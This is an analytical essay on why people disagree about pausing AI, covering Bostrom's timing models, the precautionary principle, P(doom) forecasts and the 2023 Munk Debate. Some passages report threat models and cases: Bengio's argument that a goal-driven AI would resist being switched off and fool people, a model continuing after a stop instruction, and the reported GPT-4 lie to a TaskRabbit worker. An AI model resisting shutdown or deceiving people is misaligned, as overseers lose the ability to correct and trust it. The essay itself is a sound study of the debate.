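Waiting might make superintelligence safer, so a risk threshold of 97% does not mean that anyone should launch it at 97%. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies waiting about nine years. A 20% risk justifies about eight months, and a 5% risk justifies no wait. The model probably exaggerates the harm of short waits. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year.

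Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, when developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it before deploying it widely. A pause that came too early might achieve little and make people less willing to stop again. He does not recommend a particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret military projects to a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

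In 2003 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, if all the people who might one day live count. The contrast with 2026 comes almost entirely from whose lives he included. The result of a simpler model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also depends on whose interests count. A risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more.

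### Taking the risk on other people's behalf

A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of an AI disaster that killed everyone. Suppose AI would otherwise add 20 years to every life. A woman with five years left would live longer on average if AI went ahead, as long as the risk of such a disaster was below 80%. Her grandson, with 60 years left, would gain only if the risk was below 25%. If both put the risk at 50%, they agree on P(doom), but she would gain on average from going ahead and he would lose.

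Bostrom recognises such conflicts. By his reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and a government that gave priority to the worst off should hurry. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept more risk, because extra money would improve their lives more. But knowing that the grandmother would gain doesn't settle whether she may risk her grandson's life, or whether he may make her wait.

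Readers raised the issue of consent when they discussed Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. One objected that his surgery analogy left out the patient's own wishes. People may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years includes none of this. Another pointed out that people now alive care about humanity's future, so counting only their interests does not mean ignoring it. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*, although at 58 he is closer than most people to the age at which Bostrom's argument favours haste.

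When people asked who had given OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson asked in return who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet, and by what right anyone could now take AI away. Agreeing on P(doom) may settle very little between people who disagree about who needs whose permission.

The models also assume that people know how much risk they would accept, and there is little evidence that they do. Aaronson is guessing when he says his own limit "might be as high as" a given figure. Bostrom's nearest evidence is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less. The people appointed to decide for the patients had underestimated how much they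 wanted to live. These patients were choosing between time and health, not risking extinction, but their answers suggest that preferences about survival can shift and that other people misjudge them.

### When people with the same P(doom) disagree about a pause

Most of these calculations compare building AI with giving it up, but the pause letter asked for a pause of only six months. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people die in six months, or 0.39% of the world's population. Suppose an AI would have prevented all of those deaths, but a pause delayed it by six months. The pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.39 percentage points, assuming that only people now alive count and that every death counts equally.

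To justify the pause, a person who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would need to believe that it removed about a fiftieth of the risk. At 1%, the pause would have to remove well over a third. At 0.12%, the median estimate of the more sceptical forecasters mentioned earlier, even removing the whole risk would not be enough.

Now suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and expect a pause to cut it by a tenth, which would prevent 8 million expected deaths. As in the earlier example, they could disagree about the pause because only one counts future generations. But they should also disagree if both count only the living, and one expects AI to end all death while the other expects it to prevent one death in a hundred. The first would expect 31 million people to die during the pause whom AI would have saved, and the second would expect 310,000. Only evidence about medicine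 could settle which of them was right.

If both put the chance at 20% and still expected the pause to cut it by a tenth, the pause would prevent 160 million expected deaths. Both should then support it, whether or not they count future generations and however optimistic they are about medicine. They would be more likely to disagree about whether a pause would work or whether governments had the right to impose one.

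At a P(doom) of 20%, there is much more room to disagree about a permanent ban. If AI would bring only fast growth, a person with γ = 2 should support the ban and a person with γ close to 1 should oppose it, because their thresholds are 4.9% and 35%. People could also disagree because they expect different benefits. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, P(doom) is 19% and the chance of vast, lasting abundance is 6%. In another, P(doom) is 15% and the chance of abundance is 65%. Two people with these views would give similar estimates of P(doom), but one would lose about ten times as large a chance of abundance under a ban.

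## Precaution, innovation and the burden of proof

A threshold is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare it with, and many people in the 2023 disputes thought nobody had a reliable estimate. They argued instead about the *burden of proof*, or who must show what before developers go ahead or governments stop them.

### Weak and strong precaution

Under the *precautionary principle*, people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Governments agreed to a weak form of the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can accept this weak form and still reject a measure as too expensive.

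The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful to show first that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, issued by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, took this view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that doing nothing can be dangerous too. If a new drug might have deadly side effects but patients will die without it, a rule against unproven risks forbids both selling the drug and withholding it.

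The opposite presumption is that people may develop a technology freely until somebody shows it does harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this "permissionless innovation". The choice between the two presumptions matters most when little is known about the risk. Suppose two people agree that nobody can say how dangerous the next AI model will be. One wants developers to wait until they can show it is safe, and the other wants them to continue until a critic can show it isn't. They would disagree about a pause without disagreeing about the probability of harm.

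The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because it demanded well-justified confidence and not just a lack of evidence of harm. But it applied this demand only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and would have required less of systems with smaller potential effects.

The pause letter's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" was stricter than the OECD AI principles it cited as a precedent in a footnote, which require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". For example, a surgeon may reasonably take a 5% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but the operation would not be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

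The Future of Life Institute made a more modest argument in its FAQs. It expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with the best people at almost any task, sooner than many people did. It admitted that it might be wrong, but thought the implications for society would be profound if it was right. Someone who accepts only weak precaution could agree with that and still think a pause went too far.

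### The case for innovation

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued against the pause in their broadcast of 7 April 2023. Two months later Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defended rapid development more broadly. All three claimed both that the danger was not real and that restrictions would do too much harm or would not work.

| Claim | Ng and LeCun | Andreessen |
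|---|---|---|
| The danger is unreal | AI will not want to dominate people, and human-level AI is a long way off | AI is not alive and has no goals |
| Delay costs too much | Better models would help people in education and healthcare | Developing AI is a moral obligation, and China might win the race |
| Restrictions will not work | Competing laboratories and countries will not stop, and six months is too short to matter | The knowledge is everywhere, so only a totalitarian government could stop AI |

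According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. But he thought that only social species such as humans had an urge to dominate, and that engineers could design machines without it. He thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build a superintelligent system but not smart enough to give it good objectives. He also thought it was too early to work out how to make such systems safe, since nobody could design a seatbelt before the car was invented.

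Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) called the fear of extinction a "category error". He wrote that AI was mathematics and code, and would no more come alive than a toaster. This is weaker than LeCun's argument, because a machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. Bengio's July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, pointed out that goal-driven AI systems already existed, and that the danger depended on a system's abilities and goals. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen called AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treated it as mere code when dismissing its dangers. Jacobs also saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he was objecting only to Andreessen's reasoning.

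LeCun compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he blamed for turning a centre of science into an intellectual backwater. He accepted that printing had contributed to a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe, but thought the Enlightenment and democracy had made up for it. That is a judgment about how to weigh deaths against progress, which historical evidence cannot settle. The comparison exaggerates what would be lost in a pause, though, because the Ottoman restrictions lasted for generations and the institute had asked for six months.

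Ng also thought six months was too short to do much good. He imagined that AGI was 50 years away and could not see how a six-month pause would help with the remaining 49 and a half years. A week after the broadcast, Ng (2023) argued in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that a pause would slow down valuable innovations and have little useful impact. Both claims can be true if the benefits are close and the danger is decades away. A teacher or a patient would then lose six months of better tools, while the people designing AGI would gain almost nothing. How Ng weighed the harms and benefits of a pause therefore depended on his forecast, and someone who expected AGI in five years could share his concern for patients and still want a pause.

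### What would have changed their minds

In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Some had already halted their experiments because of the possible hazards. The institute cited Asilomar in its FAQs as a precedent for the pause. Ng thought the biologists had been right to take precautions, because a virus could escape and even the most powerful governments could not recall it. He rejected the comparison because he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping and thought governments could make companies shut down their servers.

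Ng therefore accepted precaution before anyone had been hurt, provided the danger was plausible and hard to reverse. The institute agreed with him on this but disagreed about whether AI posed such a danger. Good evidence that an AI system could copy itself beyond its developers' control should have moved him towards restricting research, although he might still have thought a six-month pause was unworkable.

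When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun set a different condition. He distinguished "real harm" from "imagined harm" and said that developers should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but that nobody should ban AI research. He pointed out that early cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and that people made them safer over time. This approach works when the first accidents are small enough to learn from, but it would fail if an accident killed everyone. LeCun was confident in it because he believed AI did not differ fundamentally from earlier technologies.

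LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products that endangered the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, so he was relying on a fairly strong form of precaution. He also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. The institute wanted to stop developers before they trained a model, while LeCun wanted governments to step in when a product reached the public. Which approach is better depends partly on whether a model can do serious damage before its release.

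Another person asked why LeCun and Bengio disagreed about the pause. LeCun answered that Bengio, an old friend, had signed the letter because his political opinions were slightly different. He said Bengio thought it was intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit, and that he himself disagreed. LeCun thus attributed their disagreement at least partly to values, even though he had just spent much of the broadcast arguing that the danger was improbable. Bengio's later essay only partly supports this explanation. Bengio did fear that a corporation could abuse the power of AGI, but his main argument was that nobody knew how to control such a system.

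Andreessen would probably have been harder to persuade than either of them. He thought stopping AI would take so much oppression "that we would not have a society left to protect". In October 2023 he published a manifesto that listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the slogans of a campaign against technology and life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) commented that he would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save. He resembles David in the example where he and Clara are far apart on both probability and threshold, so convincing Andreessen that the danger was real might not have been enough to make him support a pause.

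Andreessen also asked what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. These are good questions, especially for people who want a pause and must say when it should end. But his own prediction that AI will never develop a will of its own is no easier to test. He asked only the other side for a test, and so assumed that development should continue until their prediction passed one.

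### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thought society should go ahead with AI even though nobody could predict its effects. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023), which first appeared on his blog that March, he argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had known what was coming either. He thought the right response to predictions of doom was "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He distrusted long chains of argument about extinction because it is easier to imagine how things might collapse than how they might remain stable. He expected people to become more pessimistic the longer they talked.

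Cowen then imagined a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option. Americans had lived through decades of relative safety and slow technological change, he argued, and that period was ending whether or not they built AI. If they held back, they would still face upheaval and might get nothing in return, and China could take the lead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

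Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He tested three versions of Cowen's argument on the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the starship was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring.

The first version was that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so people should assume that AI won't either unless there is strong evidence that it will. Alexander replied that the result depends on what AI is compared with. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and each time the predecessor died out. The second version was that extinction is only one of many possible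 outcomes, so its chance must be small. But anyone can add outcomes to the list, and they need not be equally likely. The aliens might be missionaries, or might want to buy uranium, but listing these possibilities doesn't make an attack less likely. The third version was that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors who told people early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, when nobody had yet studied the question.

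Alexander was right that ignorance does not make a danger small. Cowen was making an estimate when he called extinction a "distant possibility", though he gave no number. Alexander put the chance at 33% and complained that Cowen's phrase could mean 1% or 33%, which would call for very different policies.

But Alexander's own rule, that people who know nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is also doubtful. Someone who knew nothing about the aliens would then give a 50% chance to their being hostile, 50% to their being missionaries and 50% to their being traders. These add up to 150%, which is impossible if the aliens can be only one of the three. Cowen was right to be suspicious of precise numbers based on so little evidence.

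Cowen also made an argument that Alexander barely addressed. If refusing AI is dangerous too, uncertainty about AI is not enough to justify a pause, because people have to compare two unknown futures. Despite his radical agnosticism, Cowen was very confident about that comparison. He expected AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, and he dismissed international cooperation as unavailable.

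Cowen's objections were also partly about values. On the EconTalk podcast that May, which he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people who feared extinction needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. A more convincing case would not necessarily answer his objection about freedom and state power.

### Inductive risk

Critics who call extinction "speculation", as Melanie Mitchell did at the Munk Debate, may mean that nobody has observed such an event or has a tested theory of how it would happen. That is true. They may also mean that the evidence is too weak to act on, which raises the question of how strong it would have to be.

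The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave an influential answer in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. Rudner thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

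Suppose two scientists agree that there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. One thinks that ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so she wants to act on any chance above 1%. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so he wants to wait until the chance is above 50%. He may call the danger speculative while she calls it well supported, which would sound like a disagreement about the facts even though they have the same evidence and estimate.

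The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so a scientist who declared it "safe" would be making a choice that belonged to the doctor or the vet. On this view, the two scientists should both report 10% and let a government choose between thresholds of 1% and 50%. The substitution test likewise depends on separating a person's probability from their threshold.

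Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure, and had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancerous tumours. Counting borderline cases as cancer risked needless regulation, while not counting them risked missing a danger to the public. Any probability calculated from their results depended on these choices.

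Researchers who test AI face similar borderline cases. If a model keeps running after an instruction to stop, one tester might record an error, while another might record an attempt to resist control. Their estimates of the danger could then differ partly because they worry about making different mistakes.

Douglas later argued that people may legitimately use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. Someone who wants a cure for cancer can reasonably demand strong evidence before agreeing to delay AI, but wanting the cure doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

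### Whether estimates of P(doom) can guide policy

Jeffrey's division of labour requires experts to have a probability worth reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that experts have no such probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory from which to estimate its probability. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which Kapoor and Narayanan called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

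In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while a quarter of the experts put it at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record would not show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Kapoor and Narayanan imagined one forecaster who always knew the true probability of an event and another who was just as good but never gave a figure below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring method. The second forecaster could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing from the scores.

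Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority, but they objected to using such estimates to justify restrictions. They argued that governments in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. They acknowledged that forecasters might also underestimate the danger, but found the reasons for thinking so less persuasive. They left those reasons out of the discussion because nobody was using low estimates to justify restricting freedom.

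Bengio's essay of the same year instead puts the burden of proof on those who see nothing to worry about. He agreed that the future was very uncertain, but thought that with so much at stake, people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He recalled that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers had expected such abilities to be decades away. AGI could also arrive suddenly, while laws and treaties take years to write, so a government that waited for a reliable probability might get one too late to act on it.

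Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed with Bengio less about the facts than it seems. They did not claim to know that the existential risk from AI was tiny, nor did he claim to know that it was large. They disagreed about what governments should do while the risk was uncertain, which depends on whether people fear losing freedom needlessly more than failing to prevent a catastrophe. Part of the dispute was still factual, because Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody could estimate the risk, they could not be confident that restrictions would increase it.

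Bengio claimed that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, and that even doubling life expectancy would not be worth the risk of everyone dying. But the conclusions of decision theory depend on the probabilities and values people put into it, and in Jones's model some reasonable values would justify taking a considerable risk in exchange for longer lives. Decision theory supports precaution if the danger is large enough or the benefits can wait. Bengio thought the benefits could wait, and was willing to see a cure for cancer arrive a little later.

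Jeffrey's advice still works for some decisions. Suppose the AI experts in the tournament agree on how high the chance of extinction must be to justify each policy. At least three quarters of them should support a policy worth adopting above a 0.1% chance, and at least three quarters should oppose one worth adopting only above 30%. In both cases, policymakers wouldn't need to know which expert was right. At a threshold of 3%, the experts would split evenly, and a government would have to choose whom to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly recommended policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Safety research might meet that standard, but a long halt to AI development probably would not.

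Another of their readers raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. The threshold formula uses the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, but it is unclear what "nobody acts" means, because companies already try to make AI controllable for customers who want products that do what they are told. Two forecasters could report different probabilities just because one assumed companies would make much more effort than the other did.

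### Trump's remarks and the race with China

The US president, Donald Trump, has sometimes denied the danger and sometimes set a limit on what he would give up to prevent it. On 14 September 2026 he declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) noted that he compared it to warnings about climate change. Taken literally, this is a claim about likelihood, and it implies that any sacrifice to prevent such a catastrophe would be wasted. Yet ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, though no guardrail would be needed if the danger were imaginary.

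In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The remark mainly ranks priorities and includes no estimate of the danger, so it does not show whether he had changed his mind since September. He may have meant guardrails against fraud or cyberattacks, which a person could want while still dismissing the risk of extinction.

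If Trump meant what he said in September, evidence that AI could escape human control should matter to him. The condition he set in November would still rule out guardrails that gave China a long lead, unless he came to fear AI more than losing the race. Andreessen ranked the risks similarly in 2023, when he called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI.

How far a guardrail would set the United States back is a factual question. The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQs that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by launching a system they could not control. If the institute was right, someone who cared most about staying ahead of China could still have signed the pause letter.

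## The Munk Debate and other broadcast debates

In the April 2023 broadcast, LeCun spoke with Ng, who was sympathetic to his views. On 22 June, in a sold-out hall in Toronto, he and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended.

### What counted as a threat

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, gave each speaker six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of discussion and four closing statements followed. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Griffiths used Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is not limited to extinction. This source is an automatic summary of the recording and sometimes mixes up the speakers.

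The motion seemed to be about probability alone, since it included no policy and no comparison with present harms, but it didn't specify how likely a catastrophe had to be to count as a threat, or by when it might happen. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," Tegmark said, while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both could be right, since a risk of one in 100 million is not zero but is negligible to most people. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a forum post that quotes both remarks, concludes that the speakers were not really debating the motion as worded, and suggests that a better motion would have been about slowing AI research for the sake of humanity.

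Anyone voting on the motion had to judge how likely a disaster was and how likely it had to be to justify a yes vote. Tegmark said in his closing statement that even a small chance of disaster was enough. LeCun and Mitchell's side set a much higher standard, arguing that no demonstrable risk justified a pause.

### Tegmark and Bengio's case

Griffiths also interviewed the four speakers separately before the debate. In Griffiths (2023), Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicted with human survival, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. Someone like a mass shooter might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or competition might push people out, as companies, armies and governments that kept humans in charge fell behind those that handed decisions to AI, until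 people were neither in control nor needed.

Tegmark said many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. He argued on stage that technology had become capable of more damage over time, from thrown rocks to nuclear weapons. He thought trial and error could make weaker technologies safe but would not work for one as powerful as superhuman AI.

Bengio was less sure about the timing. He told Griffiths that AI smarter than people might be a few years or decades away, and that he would worry either way because governments had done "not much" about climate change over decades. He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. He compared it to human intuition without the deliberate reasoning that lets people check a thought before acting on it, but he knew that many researchers were trying to add that reasoning.

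LeCun argued, as he had in April, that machines need not have an urge to dominate. Bengio answered that a machine could become dangerous without one. Almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off. To keep running, it may need to control its surroundings, which could mean pleasing people or fooling them. Bengio also thought it "almost certain" that once such systems were widely available, somebody would misuse them through malice or misunderstanding.

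### LeCun and Mitchell's case

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". In April he had argued that it was too early to work on making such systems safe, using seatbelts as an example. He now made the same point to Griffiths, using the example of turbojets in 1930. He expected developers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could run in isolation and turn off. On stage he described starting at about the level of a mouse and adding intelligence only after each version had proved safe.

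He thought the kind of language model behind ChatGPT was "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that more controllable designs would replace it within five years. He proposed "objective-driven" AI, which would pursue set objectives within fixed safety constraints and might have built-in emotions such as empathy. He expected that if someone used AI to do harm, the "good people" would win because they were more numerous and better funded, and would have more powerful AI.

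Mitchell doubted that superhuman AI was coming in the foreseeable future. She told Griffiths that existing systems had no desires or agency. They learned passively from text, while people learn from infancy by acting on the world, and much of what people know is not written down. On stage she pointed out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also predicted superintelligent machines and been wrong.

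Mitchell also called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people at everything but lacked common sense. She argued that a machine that smart, if asked to fix climate change, would understand that people did not want it to exterminate humanity. She had made a similar argument against Stuart Russell in a 2021 podcast debate, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist understands that his victims want to keep their savings.

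Some of the disagreement was about what existing systems had done. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person had typed everything in and suggested hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit. She thought reports like this exaggerated what AI could do by leaving out how much people were involved.

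The table sorts the speakers' main claims. "Mixed" means that a claim depends on both a probability and a value.

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI near? | Perhaps one or two years away | A few years to a few decades away | Coming, but gradually and with new designs | Not in the foreseeable future | Probability |
| Can people control it? | Not unless safety work catches up | Nobody yet knows how | Yes, through careful engineering | Current AI has no goals of its own to control | Probability |
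| How likely is a catastrophe? | Above zero, which is enough to count | Too plausible to take a chance on | Negligible | Too speculative to call a threat | Mixed |
| What does attention to it cost? | Little, and it speeds up safety research | Little, and it helps people prepare | Too much caution would delay AI's benefits | It distracts from bias and disinformation | Mixed |

None of these claims is purely about values. Nobody on stage argued that better medicine would justify a serious chance of extinction, or that people alive today mattered more than their descendants.

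### Two reasons for a low estimate

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side but disagreed about what AI would become. One speaker, evidently Tegmark, compared the debate to a boat trip down a river. In this comparison, Bengio warned of a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubted there was one, and LeCun was confident that the passengers would work out what to do when they got closer.

The probability of a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI is the product of two others:

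P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superhuman AI) × P(catastrophe if someone builds it)

Mitchell mainly disputed the probability that anyone will build superhuman AI, and LeCun the probability that it would then cause a catastrophe. Neither gave figures. As a hypothetical example, both might put the overall chance of a catastrophe over the next 30 years at one in 10,000. Mitchell might get there by multiplying a 1% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI by a 1% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and LeCun by multiplying 90% by one in 9,000.

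If a breakthrough made superhuman AI certain to arrive within the 30 years, Mitchell's estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 1%, while LeCun's would barely change. Evidence that developers cannot control advanced systems should raise LeCun's estimate much more than Mitchell's. If both learned that a catastrophe was certain once superhuman AI existed, his estimate would rise to 90%, but hers only to 1%.

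People confused the two probabilities after the debate. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt, who thought the existential risk was serious, compared the speakers' positions and gave Bengio's estimate of that risk as 10–50%. A correction, evidently from Bengio, explained that this was the chance of superhuman AI. Bengio had got the figure by asking for a show of hands at a workshop, where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

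### Applying the substitution test

By the same test, the dispute over the motion was about the threshold for calling a risk a threat. LeCun thought the catastrophic scenarios were impossible to disprove, and one of the opponents, apparently Mitchell, accepted that the risk was not zero. If they had adopted Tegmark's standard, under which any risk above zero is a threat, they would have had to vote for the motion without changing their estimates.

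But hardly anyone would make sacrifices to reduce every risk above zero. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, though von Wendt gives no period for the figure. That chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 expected deaths. The test is more informative when applied to whether developers should carry on.

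LeCun's position depends on probability. He told Griffiths that if engineers could not make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it", citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous. If he came to believe that AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, he should by his own account want developers to stop. If he kept his own estimate but adopted James Koppel's threshold of 1% or less, his position would not change unless that threshold were almost zero.

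LeCun's estimate also depends on a forecast about how people will behave. He saw no incentive for anyone without bad intentions to build dangerous machines. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already led companies to ignore old warnings against connecting powerful systems to the internet and teaching them to write code. Erez Firt, who works on AI and the humanities at the University of Haifa, made a similar objection in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* (2023). He wrote that people have always tried to build things safely, but disasters still happened, such as Chernobyl and baby formula that killed children. So LeCun could be right that safe AI is possible and still wrong about whether companies will wait for it.

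Mitchell is harder to classify. She refused to give a probability, although von Wendt thought it obvious that hers would have been even lower than LeCun's. She did not rule out an eventual catastrophe, telling Griffiths in an interview that nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years. She also called misuse by a bad actor "the only plausible" route to an existential catastrophe, but did not believe AI would give such a person a uniquely powerful weapon. She thought modern society's many layers of institutions and technologies would get in the way. One listener recalled another interview in which she accepted that existential risk was possible but considered it a lower priority than other problems.

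If Mitchell had accepted Bengio's or Tegmark's probability, she would have lost her main argument, that the danger was speculation without evidence. She might still have objected to prioritizing extinction, because she feared that talk of it would distract people from disinformation and bias. She also feared that such talk could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits, and compared restricting AI because of unfounded fears to restricting vaccines for the same reason. But vaccines have been through trials, and she could not have used the comparison if she had thought AI was as dangerous as Bengio did. Nothing she said indicates that she would have tolerated a high risk of extinction. Her low estimate can explain her opposition, so her opposition is little evidence of how much risk she would have accepted.

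### The confusions that Byrnes found

Steven Byrnes thought the two sides had often talked past each other, partly because they treated future safety work differently. LeCun saw no existential threat because he thought engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. An outside observer may think fires hardly ever spread, but the fire chief has to think about the danger constantly, because fires would spread if the fire service stopped working. When LeCun described his safety proposals, Bengio answered that they implied "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

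Two people who agree on every fact can still give very different estimates of the danger, depending on whether they count future safety work. Suppose both think the chance of catastrophe is 20% without any more safety work, and that the work companies are likely to do will remove 99% of that risk. If one reports a danger of 20% and the other 0.2%, the substitution test would wrongly identify a disagreement about probability. Byrnes thought this confusion was fairly minor in the debate itself. It did not apply to Mitchell, who expected no existential risk in the foreseeable future with or without safety work.

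The speakers also shifted from whether AI was a threat to how soon it would become one. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He understood both LeCun and LeCun's opponents to think that human-level or superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, though LeCun expected it to come from something other than language models. Byrnes also doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, but he thought this had little to do with the motion, which covered all AI research. He was annoyed with his own side too, because he thought Bengio had nearly conceded that the danger was worth worrying about only if it was less than 20 years away.

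Mitchell never defined the "foreseeable future". If she meant 20 years and Bengio was thinking of the whole century, they could have given very different probabilities without disagreeing. Byrnes thought 30 years should count as foreseeable, since people routinely plan that far ahead for pensions, infrastructure and climate change. He also doubted anyone could be 99% sure that the necessary advances were more than 30 years away.

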